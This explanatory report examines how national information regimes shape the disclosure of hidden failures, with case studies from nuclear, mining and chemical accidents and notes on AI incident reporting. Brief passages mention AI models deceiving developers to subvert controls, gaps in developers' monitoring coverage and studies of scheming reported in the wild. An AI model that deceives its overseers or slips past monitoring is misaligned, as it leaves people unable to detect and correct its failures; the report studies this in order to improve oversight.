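# National information regimes and the public disclosure of serious AI failures

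## What is an information regime, and how does a hidden failure become public?

An information regime is the set of laws, institutions and habits that determine who in a country must report a failure, to whom, who may publish it and who risks punishment for doing so. Every country has one, even if nobody designed it. Operators and governments have kept quiet about reactor accidents, mine disasters, chemical leaks, epidemics and software breaches, and the political system alone may not explain their silence. A newer question is whether differences between countries also determine which failures of artificial intelligence (AI) the world hears about.

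A country's information regime matters because most of the evidence about how advanced AI systems fail starts out in private hands. Developers use models internally for training, testing and their own work, sometimes long before release. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, a criminological study of that year's incidents, point out that the organisation operating an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) also controls the record of what the agent did, how that record is labelled and when anything is announced. Some failures reach outsiders who keep their own logs, as the breach of the model-hosting company Hugging Face did in July 2026, but a failure that stays inside a test environment may not reach any outsider.

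Political scientists use "regime" in two senses. In *Regime*, Ganis uses it for the rules that determine who gets the main offices of state and how binding decisions are made. In *The Demand for International Regimes*, Keohane (1982) applied it to the principles, norms, rules and procedures around which states' expectations converge. An information regime is closer to Keohane's sense because it includes unwritten habits as well as statutes, but it operates inside one country.

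The term "political system" covers at least five things that affect disclosure. Elections determine whether rulers must answer to voters for a disaster. Press freedom determines whether a reporter who has the story can publish it. Secrecy laws restrict disclosure on certain subjects, in democracies too. The independence of courts and regulators determines whether anyone can force a powerful organisation to release documents. Corporate confidentiality (contracts, trade secrets, legal privilege) restricts disclosure before the state is involved. A country can hold clean elections and still have severe secrecy laws, and an autocracy can censor its newspapers while running a strict safety inspectorate. A definition of transparency in the Carter Center's *General Definitions* similarly divides the idea into open government, information laws, whistleblower protection, an investigative press and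 civil society. It omits corporate confidentiality, which may matter most for AI.

### Which failures count

A serious incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to grave harm. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared legal definitions in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that they differ. The European Union's AI Act covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. In each case the harm must have happened. California's SB 53, which uses the term "critical safety incident", is broader in one respect. A model that deceives its developer to subvert controls can qualify before anyone is hurt, provided that the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke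 it.

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is still no settled way to distinguish a near miss from an incident. The choice of dividing line affects how many failures a country appears to have.

A warning shot is an AI failure short of catastrophe that gives evidence of a larger danger to those who learn of it. If only six engineers know of a near miss, it can warn only those six.

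### The chain of disclosure

A failure becomes known abroad in steps. Someone notices it, that person reports it upwards, an authority learns of it, the public learns of it, and finally other countries do. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar funnel for public databases of AI incidents and stresses that the biases at each stage multiply. If each of the five steps after the failure happens 80% of the time, only about a third of failures become known abroad.

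Many failures go unnoticed at the start, without anyone hiding them. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two cases it later reported, and that Anthropic's first scan for incidents missed one of four incidents. Even when people notice harm, the failure stays hidden if nobody connects the harm to AI. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes until the lender replaces it, without anyone ever identifying the pattern.

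The next link, reporting upwards, is hard to observe from outside, so a leaked Chinese e-mail archive is unusually valuable. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, used it to study 643 internal reports by one prefecture's propaganda department, covering 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014. They could see which complaints the department sent to the province. It tended to pass on complaints about pollution or schools and to withhold those accusing the prefecture's own officials, or counties whose leaders had ties to them. The department mostly omitted information and seldom falsified it. The steps need not come in order, because most of the complaints stayed online on sites the prefecture could not censor, where citizens could read accusations that the department had left out of its reports to the province.

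A similar break occurs in companies. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a survey of how AI developers handle reports of flaws in their models, found little evidence that they publish those reports or share them with competitors whose models might have the same weakness. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how fear of liability leads firms to hide forensic findings that could be used as evidence of negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, but it finds no reason that AI would be different.

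Even a failure that reaches an authority may not become public. Confidential reporting informs only the authority, and Mengesha and colleagues observe that neither the European nor the Californian rules oblige anyone to publish the reports. A failure may also remain unknown to the public abroad. News-based databases favour dramatic events with English-language coverage. A government that discovers a foreign failure through its spies may keep quiet to protect them, one of the disclosure dilemmas that Carnegie and Carson examine in *Secrets in Global Governance*. But foreigners can also learn of a failure before the domestic public does, as when Swedish technicians detected radiation from Chernobyl in 1986 before Moscow had announced an accident.

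A failure nobody noticed and a failure somebody hid look the same from outside, but they need different remedies. Better monitoring helps with unnoticed failures, but it does not stop a manager from reading an alert and deleting it. Some cases fall in between, because a company that expects a plaintiff to obtain the findings of an investigation has a reason not to investigate.

### When concealment pays

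A simple inequality captures the incentive. An operator who knows of a failure gains by concealing it when

*p × F < C*

where *p* is the chance of exposure, *F* the penalty for concealment if the failure comes out, and *C* the cost of disclosing it at once. Let *C* be 10 and *F* be 30, in whatever units the operator cares about. Hiding then costs 30*p* on average, so concealment pays whenever the chance of exposure is below one in three. At one in four, the operator expects to lose 7.5 by hiding and 10 by owning up. At one in two, hiding costs 15.

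(*F* here is the whole loss on exposure. If the operator would pay the original 10 as well as a penalty of 30, the threshold drops to one in four.)

Policy can change any of these terms. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) proposes whistleblower programmes, which would raise *p*. Heavier fines raise *F*. A safe harbour, meaning a rule that shields those who report promptly from some penalties or legal uses of the report, lowers *C*; cutting *C* from 10 to 5 lowers the threshold to one in six. Such a rule can be combined with a duty to report. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives the example of European aviation, where the law makes some reports compulsory, removes identifying details and takes a non-punitive approach to the reporter.

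In open countries, free newspapers and strong courts make exposure more likely, but they also make an honest admission more expensive, because lawsuits and a falling share price follow it. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, found that share prices dropped by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the news of an alleged fraud. That figure measures the effect of exposure rather than voluntary admission, but it gives some idea of what executives fear. The person deciding whether to disclose a failure may also not be the one who suffers if it comes out later. A plant manager two years from retirement, for example, may care little about a scandal that breaks in five years.

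The chance of exposure depends heavily on how many disclosure channels exist (the operator, a regulator, an insider, a victim, the press, a court, a foreign observer) and on whether they are independent. Suppose four independent channels each have a 30 percent chance of exposing a failure. The chance that all four miss it is 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the chance of exposure is 76 percent. If one censor controls all four, so that they open or close together, the chance of exposure stays at 30 percent. With these figures in the inequality, the operator's expected loss from hiding the failure is 9 under the censor and nearly 23 without one, compared with 10 for disclosing it, so hiding is the better choice only under the censor.

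Evidence from American corporate fraud suggests that hidden failures become public through several different channels. Dyck and colleagues traced who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17 percent, the media for 13, industry regulators for 13, auditors for 10 and the Securities and Exchange Commission for only 7. These channels may not have been independent, since an employee may have secretly tipped off the journalist. A broad confidentiality agreement could also close several channels at once, without any state censorship.

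Insiders also weigh the risks of speaking out against the rewards. Among employees who blew the whistle under their own names, 82 percent alleged that they lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered. Financial rewards make employees more likely to come forward. In health care, where whistleblowers can more often claim 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.

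### Why some autocrats publish

Many autocrats publish a fair amount, although on this reasoning those who control the channels should publish nothing. In *Why do Autocrats Disclose?*, Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018) argue that the choice depends on whom the leader fears. Public economic data let citizens see that others share their view of the government, which makes mass protest easier. Protest may spread when a coup weakens the regime, and an uprising could remove the plotters along with the leader. A ruler who fears his colleagues more than the public can therefore gain by publishing, because it makes a coup more dangerous for those who attempt it.

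In their model, the leader takes a share λ of national income, more than half, and the elite gets the rest. The chance that protest topples the regime, *q*, rises with disclosure, and a coup multiplies it by ω, a number above 1. A loyal elite expects (1 − *q*)(1 − λ)*r*, where *r* is a bonus for sticking together. An elite that ousts the leader expects (1 − ω*q*)λ. The leader discloses just enough to make loyalty the better choice for the elite. With illustrative values of λ = 0.6, *r* = 1 and ω = 2, this requires *q* to reach 25 percent. For a more entrenched leader, with ω = 3, about 14 percent is enough, so he discloses less.

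The data fit this account but don't establish cause. Hollyer and colleagues measured openness by whether governments supplied 240 World Bank statistics between 1980 and 2010. Autocracies one standard deviation more open had a 35 to 40 percent lower hazard of a coup. These estimates are imprecise because they rest on fewer than 40 coups, and one confidence interval runs from 3 to 58 percent. Leaders disclosed more in their first five years, and personalist dictators disclosed less. Democracies disclosed more than autocracies on average.

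That finding also concerns economic statistics, and the same logic may not apply to news of an explosion at a state factory. A more direct reason for a government to want the truth about accidents is to control its subordinates. China's central government automated air-quality monitoring to stop suspected tampering by local officials. Using the differing dates on which cities switched over, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* that reported concentrations of PM10, a form of particle pollution, rose by 35 percent at once and stayed up. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose. In this case, an autocracy's central government made the public better informed, against the interests of local officials.

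### Measuring what stays hidden

Historical records include only the cover-ups that failed. A country with many exposed scandals may hide more than its neighbours or may be worse at hiding, and we can't tell which from the list of scandals alone. Dyck and colleagues acknowledged that their 216 cases exclude frauds that nobody caught. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem. Mengesha and colleagues warn that a raw count reflects people's readiness to report and the amount of AI in use, as well as the harm per use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which gathered reports of AI misbehaviour from posts on X, concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can determine how much higher without developers' internal monitoring data.

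Good evidence therefore needs a benchmark that the reporter does not control. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, after the scandal at its client Enron in 2001, provided one. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen, and all of them suddenly came under intense scrutiny from new auditors, journalists and investors. If such scrutiny finds fraud at nine firms in a hundred and ordinary scrutiny finds it at three, then ordinary scrutiny catches at most a third. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses this method and estimates that ordinary scrutiny catches 33 percent of frauds, with a 95 percent interval of 24 to 45 percent. The estimate assumes that Andersen's clients had been no more prone to fraud than other companies, which earlier studies of its audits support. So in a democracy with a free press, independent courts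 and a well-funded securities regulator, about two corporate frauds in three go undetected, and the real share is probably higher because intense scrutiny also misses some.

Satellite data can help check a government's official statistics. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compared official growth figures with the brightness of countries at night and estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 2 percent is reported as 2.7 percent. In a *Q&A* with the Harris School of Public Policy, Martinez added that autocracies avoid inflating figures that third parties can check, such as trade, and mostly inflate public investment and government consumption.

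AI has few such yardsticks so far. The best early example is a dataset from the independent laboratory Transluce, which reconstructed AI agents' activity from public traces that the developers did not control. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, the dataset moved the earliest known activity of this kind from May 2026 back to March 2026, and possibly to November 2025. This method works only when an agent leaves traces on someone else's systems.

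## What do nuclear and mining accidents show?

Nuclear accidents leave traces in soil, in milk and sometimes in the air of neighbouring countries, which makes them a good first test of how long a government can keep a failure secret. Two happened within a fortnight in the autumn of 1957, one at a military plant in the Soviet Union and one at a military plant in Britain. Because the plants were military, each government had a reason for secrecy beyond embarrassment.

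### Kyshtym and Windscale

On 29 September a waste tank exploded at Mayak, a secret weapons plant near the Urals town of Kyshtym, after its cooling failed without anyone noticing. According to the Environment & Society Portal, people nearby saw the sky turn bluish-violet, and the regional press suggested that polar lights had appeared unusually far south. Within days officials began ordering peasants to slaughter their livestock and bury their crops. They then emptied and demolished more than 20 villages, home to over 11,000 people, without any public explanation. Local people could work out that something had gone badly wrong at Mayak, but had no published account of the accident.

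Rumours reached American intelligence within eight months of the accident. NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a 1977 newspaper report, describes files that a citizens' group had obtained from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The earliest, dated 23 May 1958, reported that Soviet employees and visitors at the Brussels world's fair had independently described an accidental atomic explosion, which they said was common knowledge at home. They dated it to the spring of 1958, several months after the accident had actually happened. Another informant, quoted in the CIA's *Nuclear Energy and Miscellaneous Plants in and near Sverdlovsk*, said that milk and fish had been recalled from shops in a nearby town.

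The agency published none of this. A Viennese newspaper printed some details in 1959, but the accident became widely known only in November 1976, through the exiled Soviet biologist Medvedev. His *Two decades of dissidence* (1976) was mainly about Soviet scientists' quarrels with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and included the disaster as part of that story. Medvedev too had the year wrong, and nobody has been able to confirm his claim of hundreds of deaths, but he was right that stored nuclear waste had overheated and exploded.

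In an internal memorandum, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), CIA specialists called an explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event". They also advised the director against releasing an account of the accident, because Americans were arguing about reactor safety and waste storage and the agency might be drawn into the dispute. According to the Environment & Society Portal, the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960, but that is hard to reconcile with the memorandum. The agency seems to have had early rumours and aerial photographs, kept them from the public for nearly two decades, and still misunderstood the cause.

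The Soviet government admitted the 1957 accident on 16 June 1989, nearly 32 years later. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, the official news agency Tass said that nobody had been hurt and that the accident had been kept secret because the plant had a military purpose.

Windscale, in north-west England, also had a military purpose, yet the public heard about the fire there within a day. At 4.30 p.m. on 10 October 1957, staff saw red-hot uranium cartridges in the reactor. According to Hansard (1986), the record of Parliament, the UK Atomic Energy Authority issued its first statement at 1 p.m. the next day, and others on each of the next four days. The authorities then banned milk from an area of about 500 square kilometres. They could hardly have kept the ban secret, since farmers had to throw the milk away and expected payment for it. Officials in the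 Urals also took milk off sale, but they did not have to explain why.

A free press did not guarantee probing coverage. Batten (2011) notes that the media called the fire a "mishap" and played down the radioactivity, while farmers and the wider public worried about whether local food was safe.

The British government withheld the explanation of the fire. A committee under the physicist Sir William Penney interviewed 37 people at the plant and finished its work on 26 October, sixteen days after the fire. The government published a White Paper based on the committee's findings on 8 November, but kept the *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* itself closed until January 1988. Presenting the White Paper, the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Commons that he wanted to give "the fullest possible information" and that it contained "a less technical version" of Penney's report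 (Hansard, 1957). There was another reason for the rewriting, according to archive papers summarised in Learning on Screen's *Windscale accident papers released* (1988), a catalogue entry for a news broadcast. Macmillan reportedly ordered it after warnings that the original would damage confidence in the nuclear industry. He was also trying to restore nuclear co-operation with the United States, so he had to consider American readers.

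A member of Parliament asked Macmillan for an independent committee that could give the public the facts in future. Macmillan answered that the real experts all worked, in one way or another, for the Atomic Energy Authority. Newspapers and the opposition could ask questions, but the Authority was the only source of answers about the physics of the reactor.

The two countries differed far more in how soon they admitted the event than in how soon they opened their files. Penney's report came out only seventeen months before Moscow admitted anything. That comparison slightly understates Britain's early openness, because the White Paper gave a cause and an assessment of the health effects within a month, and, as a minister told the Lords in 1989, three more White Papers followed within a year.

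In the same debate, Lord Hatch of Lusby said that newly released papers described another accident at Windscale, earlier in 1957, which had affected more than 800 farms supplying milk (Hansard, 1989). If he read the papers correctly, Britain kept that accident quiet for about three decades. The later fire may have become public so quickly partly because it was too large, and the milk ban too disruptive, to hide.

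### How Chernobyl became known

The Soviet silence over Chernobyl lasted less than three days. The reactor exploded at 1.23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the nearby town of Pripyat the next day but made no public announcement until 9 p.m. on Monday, when a Moscow newsreader read out four sentences. Time reported that for six hours before the announcement, the Soviets had been telling worried Scandinavian officials that nothing had gone wrong. According to UPI (1986), the White House had apparently received no word through diplomatic channels, and the Soviet Union had never before acknowledged a nuclear accident.

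On the Monday after the Chernobyl explosion, radiation monitors at the gate of Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant sounded as employees left after crossing open ground. WISE's *Accident and immediate consequences* describes an engineer with radioactive soles on his shoes. Readings inside the reactor buildings were normal, but the managers suspected a leak at their own plant. They sent away about 800 people, according to the Kyiv Post's *The discovery*, and informed the local radio station. Forsmark had no leak, but its managers disclosed their suspicion while Moscow was still silent about Chernobyl.

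Swedish authorities took about three hours to shift their suspicion abroad, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Forsmark's warning reached the radiation protection institute at around 10 a.m. and the defence research institute, which ran a network of air filters built to verify nuclear test bans, at 12.15. Scientists at the defence institute analysed the latest filter from Stockholm. The ratios between the radioactive substances on it pointed to a reactor accident, and weather data showed that the morning's air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine. By about 1 p.m. they had excluded every Swedish reactor and listed five possible sites in the Soviet Union, including Chernobyl.

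Fallout is unusually hard to keep secret. It crosses borders, instruments can detect it in tiny amounts, and its composition indicates what kind of source released it. But someone still has to check the measurements. Radiation began to rise at some of Sweden's automatic monitoring stations on 27 April, a day before the alarm at Forsmark, but nobody began collecting their data systematically until people knew there was a problem.

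The American-funded station Radio Liberty then broadcast the Nordic readings to Soviet listeners, according to RFE/RL's *Chernobyl a radioactive emergency alarm has come from Denmark*.

It is tempting to treat Kyshtym and Chernobyl as an experiment in which the regime stayed the same and only the wind changed. Kyshtym's cloud travelled some 300 to 350 kilometres and stayed inside the Soviet Union, whereas Chernobyl's reached Scandinavia. But other things had changed too. Chernobyl was a civilian power station, the release was far larger, and Mikhail Gorbachev had begun to talk of openness. Moscow might have announced the accident eventually without any help from Sweden. The six hours of denials suggest that it would not have done so that Monday. (A treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents followed within months.)

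Most failures, including software failures, release nothing that instruments in a neighbouring country can detect, so whether they become public depends much more on an insider choosing to speak.

### The insider at TEPCO

Cracks inside a reactor do not trigger alarms in other countries. On 3 July 2000, an employee of a General Electric (GE) subsidiary that inspected reactors for the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) wrote to Japan's nuclear regulator under his own name. He said that TEPCO had falsified reports about cracks at its Fukushima No. 1 plant.

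TEPCO later said that in some cases its staff had left signs of cracks out of the Japanese version of an inspection report while mentioning them in the English version. Staff had also given a false date for the discovery of cracks in a steam dryer, and the company had no record of the underwater welding that repaired three of those cracks.

According to The Japan Times' *Agency named Tepco informant* (2002), the regulator first asked TEPCO about the problem the day after the letter, and TEPCO replied that it could not confirm it. An inspection in September found nothing. Modern Power Systems' *More utilities drawn into inspection scandal* cites some sources who said that TEPCO had destroyed inspection records and repaired the equipment, which may explain why. On 25 December the regulator contacted TEPCO again and, according to the Japan Times' unnamed sources, sent it documents with the informant's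 name and signature, in breach of the government's own policy. An article from the anti-nuclear group NIRS also reports the leak. It quotes the agency as attributing its two years of inaction to the need to protect the whistleblower and to doubts about whether it had the right to investigate.

The affair came out largely through GE, the contractor. According to TEPCO's *Outline of Related Events*, GE told the company in May 2002 about 24 further suspect cases. The regulator had by then asked GE for details of them. On 29 August the regulator published 29 cases, almost 26 months after the letter. Four days later TEPCO announced that its chairman and president would resign.

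In its preliminary findings, the regulator saw no problem with 14 of the 29 cases, which it attributed to differences of technical opinion, and thought that six might involve a failure to meet technical requirements. But neither the regulator nor the public could have judged how serious the cracks were from records that omitted them.

Japan in 2000 had competitive elections and a free press, yet it took an insider more than two years to get his warning heard. The agency that received his letter was also responsible for policy on recycling nuclear fuel, and it was part of the ministry for trade and industry. The Japan Times reported in the same article that at least 87 percent of the executives at nine power companies had donated to the governing party in 2001. These ties suggest that the regulator receiving employees' reports was not independent of the industry, though they don't prove that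 anyone protected TEPCO for political reasons.

Japan's present regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, has handled a similar tip with more care. In February 2025, a whistleblower told it that Chubu Electric had selected data to understate the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant. According to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric's Data Cherry-Picking Discovered via Whistleblowing*, the authority normally publishes its dealings with power companies but kept this case confidential, partly to protect the informant, and Chubu confirmed the fraud in December. Confidential reporting worked as intended, but the public waited most of a year to learn about the fraud.

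### Hidden deaths in Chinese coal mines

Chinese coal mining provides a larger set of concealed accidents. Yang, Krul and Sims (2022), in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups*, collected 180 of them, which killed 1,053 people, from official investigation reports, court judgments and a news archive. At least two kinds of source confirmed 70 cases. The largest accidents go back to 2002, but the data are much stronger after 2010, and the court records begin only in 2013. Mines with all the required licences accounted for 68 percent of the accidents, so small illegal pits do not explain the problem.

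In 153 cases, someone tried to hide the accident altogether. These accidents killed an average of 4.5 people. In the other 27, the mine admitted to an accident but understated the number of deaths, which averaged 13.3. Accidents that kill fewer people are easier to hide completely.

The false totals followed the government's own scale. China classifies work accidents mainly by the number of dead, and each higher class brings in a higher level of government:

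| Deaths | Who investigates | Concealed accidents found | With local officials involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 | County | 74 | 5 (7%) |
| 3 to 9 | Prefecture | 74 | 12 (16%) |
| 10 to 29 | Province | 27 | 9 (33%) |
| 30 or more | State Council | 5 | 4 (80%) |

In 25 of the 27 cases with understated death tolls, the false figure lowered the accident's severity by exactly one class. An explosion at the state-owned Babao mine in 2013 killed 36 workers, but the first report gave 29, just below the threshold for an investigation by the State Council, China's cabinet. The report on a 2017 gas explosion in Hunan gave nine deaths instead of ten.

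Officials apparently colluded more often as the death toll rose. They had more to lose from a big accident, but investigators probably also look harder at a disaster with thirty dead and so find more of the collusion, which may partly explain the pattern. The class with the highest death tolls also contains only five accidents.

Mine owners bought silence from families and sometimes from reporters. After three miners died at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan for each man, about twice the national standard of roughly 620,000. The families received a million at once and were to get 200,000 more after a month of silence and the last 100,000 after five months. They declared that the men had died of a stomach illness. At the Lijiawa mine in 2008, where 34 miners and a rescuer died, mine officials moved bodies, destroyed evidence and paid journalists 2.6 million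 yuan. The accident stayed hidden for 85 days, and prosecutors later charged ten journalists and 48 officials.

Over two decades, news reports covered at least 144 cases in which miners murdered a workmate, staged the death as an accident and demanded money from the mine's owner to keep it quiet. These cases suggest that such payments had become routine.

Only 27 percent of the concealed accidents came to light within two days, when rescuers might still have saved people, and 5 percent took more than a year. Yang and colleagues do not set out who exposed each case, but they note that local governments have limited power over newspapers based elsewhere. Even a censored country therefore has at least one channel that the people responsible for a disaster cannot close. Because the list includes only cover-ups that were exposed, we cannot use it to work out what share of accidents stays hidden.

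The criminal law allows up to three years in prison for failing to report an accident, and up to seven in extreme cases. Among 80 official investigations, 84 percent led to a fine for the company, 74 percent to fines for individuals and 61 percent to a referral for prosecution. Only 11 percent led to the mine being closed or suspended. Yang and colleagues consider this lenient. A referral rate of 61 percent is not trivial, but if mine operators weigh the expected penalty for hiding an accident against the consequences of reporting it, even a heavy penalty deters little when exposure is unlikely.

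### Why local officials deceive their own superiors

China's central government wanted fewer deaths and did not ask for any of this concealment. From 2004 it gave each province annual "death ceilings" for different kinds of accident. Officials were less likely to be promoted if their province exceeded a ceiling.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, tested whether the ceilings affected reporting as well as safety. They compared each reported total with its ceiling. Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so if the ceiling is 100 and everyone counts honestly, years with 102 deaths should be roughly as common as years with 98. Instead, they found a sharp break at the ceiling in every category of accident, with many totals just below it and far fewer just above.

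Manipulation is a more plausible explanation for such a sharp cutoff at the ceiling than real improvements in safety. Better safety could lower the whole distribution, and officials close to the limit may have made a special effort late in the year. But with a ceiling of 100, it is difficult to see how inspections could prevent the 101st death so much more reliably than the 97th. The test does not measure how many deaths provinces hid in total, because a province that hid far more than it needed to would end up well below its ceiling and would not show up at the cutoff.

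The ceilings gave local officials a reason to hide deaths from Beijing, and the reporting system let them do it. A mine manager must report an accident to the county's safety office within an hour, and that office reports it to higher levels of government. But the office depends for money on the local government, whose leaders' careers suffer when deaths exceed the ceiling. Officials one level up may also be blamed if the death toll passes a certain number, so they have little reason to question a low figure. Because Beijing can read the newspapers, officials who want to hide a disaster from it must also keep the story out of the press, and the public loses the information even when Beijing would have preferred the truth. The prefecture in Pan and Chen's leaked archive similarly hid complaints about its own officials from its superiors.

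The central government therefore cannot be sure how well its safety policy has worked. Official deaths per million tonnes of coal fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. Some of that decline is surely real, since the government closed many small and dangerous mines, but some may be due to concealment, and nobody can tell how much from the official figures alone. Secrecy can also lead directly to deaths, because the state's specialist rescue teams do not come when a mine hides an accident completely.

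### The injuries that American statistics miss

The United States also misses a great deal of workplace harm, most of it less dramatic. Its main national count of injuries comes from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers' own records. In *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?*, Rosenman and colleagues (2006) checked that survey in Michigan for 1999 to 2001. They matched the people and companies in it against four other databases, including workers' compensation claims, and found that the survey had missed 61 percent of injuries and illnesses.

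Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count fish, can estimate how many cases appear in no database. Suppose that one list contains 500 injuries, another contains 400, and 200 appear on both. The second list contains 40 percent of the injuries on the first. If it also contains 40 percent of all injuries, there must be 1,000 in total, of which 300 are on neither list. Applied to Michigan, the method raised the estimated share of injuries that the national survey missed to as much as 68 percent. This estimate assumes that the lists are independent. If an injury on one list is more likely than others to be on the next, the survey missed an even larger share.

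Much of this gap involves no cover-up. Yang and colleagues cite research on American janitors, most of whom did not know how to report an injury, while others kept quiet for fear of the consequences. They also cite a review of earlier studies in which workers failed to report between 29 and 81 percent of work-related injuries and illnesses, a range so wide that it mostly shows how much the rate depends on the workplace and the study method. Employers also have reasons to discourage reporting, because recorded injuries can raise insurance costs and attract inspectors.

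These figures can't be used to rank the two countries, because the Chinese study counts 180 proven cover-ups without estimating a rate, and the Michigan study estimates a rate without proving any cover-ups. Chinese mines presumably fail to record many minor injuries too, but the two countries differ in the kinds of events that go unreported. Local officials in China have hidden explosions that killed dozens of people, because a death toll above a threshold could end a career and they had some control over who heard about it. An American mine would struggle to report 29 deaths when 36 people had died, because relatives could go to a lawyer or a reporter, and the federal government counts workplace deaths separately, checking death certificates against other records. A strained back or gradual hearing loss gets no such scrutiny, because it harms one person at a time, reporters don't cover it,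 and often nobody can prove that work caused it.

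## What do chemical accidents show?

An explosion at a chemical plant is hard to deny in any country, because the whole town hears it. But people who can see a cloud cannot tell what it contains, how much of it they have breathed or why it escaped. The operator usually knows what was in the tank and may have reasons not to say. Four large accidents, two in democracies and two in China, give some idea of how long the public can wait to find out. (If a chemical escapes slowly and without a bang, as one did for decades from a DuPont plant in West Virginia, a company can conceal even the fact that people are drinking it.)

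### Seveso and Bhopal

On 10 July 1976, a safety disc burst on a reactor at the Icmesa chemical plant near Milan. For about twenty minutes the reactor released a dense white cloud containing a small amount of dioxin, a highly toxic by-product. The cloud contaminated the nearby town of Seveso. Poor communication between the company and the authorities caused much confusion over the next few days, according to *Icmesa chemical company, Seveso, Italy. 10th July 1976*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator.

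The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. According to EBSCO's *Italian Factory Explosion Releases Dioxin*, company representatives informed local officials of an accident on 12 July, but at first said the most harmful substance in the cloud was trichlorophenol, the chemical the plant was making. Officials therefore warned people not to eat local crops and saw no need to evacuate anyone. A provincial laboratory found evidence of dioxin on 23 July, the company confirmed it on 26 July, and the evacuation of children began the next day, 17 days after the release. A chapter published by the United Nations University gives a shorter delay of ten days before anyone publicly identified the dioxin, but adds that another ten passed before it was at all clear what to do.

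On the night of 2–3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, in central India, run by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The name of the gas came out within hours, but doctors could not get reliable information about its effects. Amnesty International's *Clouds of injustice* (2004) estimates that more than 7,000 people died within days, and EBSCO's *Toxic Gas Leaks from a Union Carbide Plant in Bhopal, India* gives estimates from 2,500 to 10,000 deaths.

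Doctors telephoned the plant and got no answer, according to Bhopal Medical Appeal's *The Bhopal Marathon*, a history by a group that campaigns for the survivors. Four hours into the leak, a magistrate went there and learned, with difficulty, what the gas was. The plant's chief medical officer then said it was only an irritant and not fatal. Union Carbide's safety manual, written ten years earlier, had warned that inhaling the gas could cause a fatal build-up of fluid in the lungs.

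It is less clear how much more the company knew. The Bhopal Medical Appeal cites an official at an American toxicology institute who said that Union Carbide may have tested the gas's long-term effects and classified the results as trade secrets. The Indian pathologist Sriramachari called the lack of toxicity data "a great impediment" to treating the victims, and Indian researchers had to start studying the gas when thousands were already ill. Doctors would have lacked this data whether Union Carbide was withholding results or had never run the tests. But the company could have told them on the first night about the warning in its manual.

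India had a free press at the time. The journalist Rajkumar Keswani had warned about the plant in a local newspaper two years before the leak, with little effect.

### The Songhua River and Tianjin

On 13 November 2005 an explosion hit a state-owned petrochemical plant in Jilin, in north-east China. Roughly 100 tonnes of benzene and related chemicals ran into the Songhua River, which supplied drinking water to Harbin, a city of several million people downstream. The operator at first denied that the blast had polluted the river. On 21 November, Harbin's government told residents it would shut off the water for several days to maintain the pipes, and only afterwards mentioned possible contamination. Reuters (2005) reported that the central government acknowledged "major pollution" on 23 November, ten days after the explosion, and that the slick reached the edge of the city the next day.

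The Songhua flows into the Amur, which forms part of the border with Russia. The Russian region of Khabarovsk was on alert by 25 November, so Russia had waited up to twelve days for a warning. But the slick was still about three weeks from the border, which gave Khabarovsk far longer to prepare than Harbin. Preparation had some value, as a United Nations situation report on ReliefWeb describes more than fifty new wells in Harbin and a smaller town downstream that cut off its river water for three days from 1 December.

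The benzene carried evidence of the accident across a border, as fallout from Chernobyl had, though much more slowly. After admitting the spill, Beijing let in a team from the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). In UNEP's *The Songhua River Spill* (2005), the team thanked Chinese officials for their "candid communication". It still suggested that both China and Russia give access to independent sampling, according to UN News' *Lessons from China's chemical plant blast should influence policy*.

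Ten years later, on 12 August 2015, a warehouse of dangerous goods exploded in the port of Tianjin. Some newsrooms received censorship orders the next day, and on 17 August the authorities told them all to withdraw their reporters and use only official information, according to the China Media Project. It quotes a Chinese journalist who urged colleagues, "Let the bans race against the truth!" Television stations cut away from each official press conference as soon as questions began, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Official stonewalling on Tianjin explosions sparks outcry*. At the 15 August press conference, officials had no answer when reporters asked why the warehouse was so close to homes.

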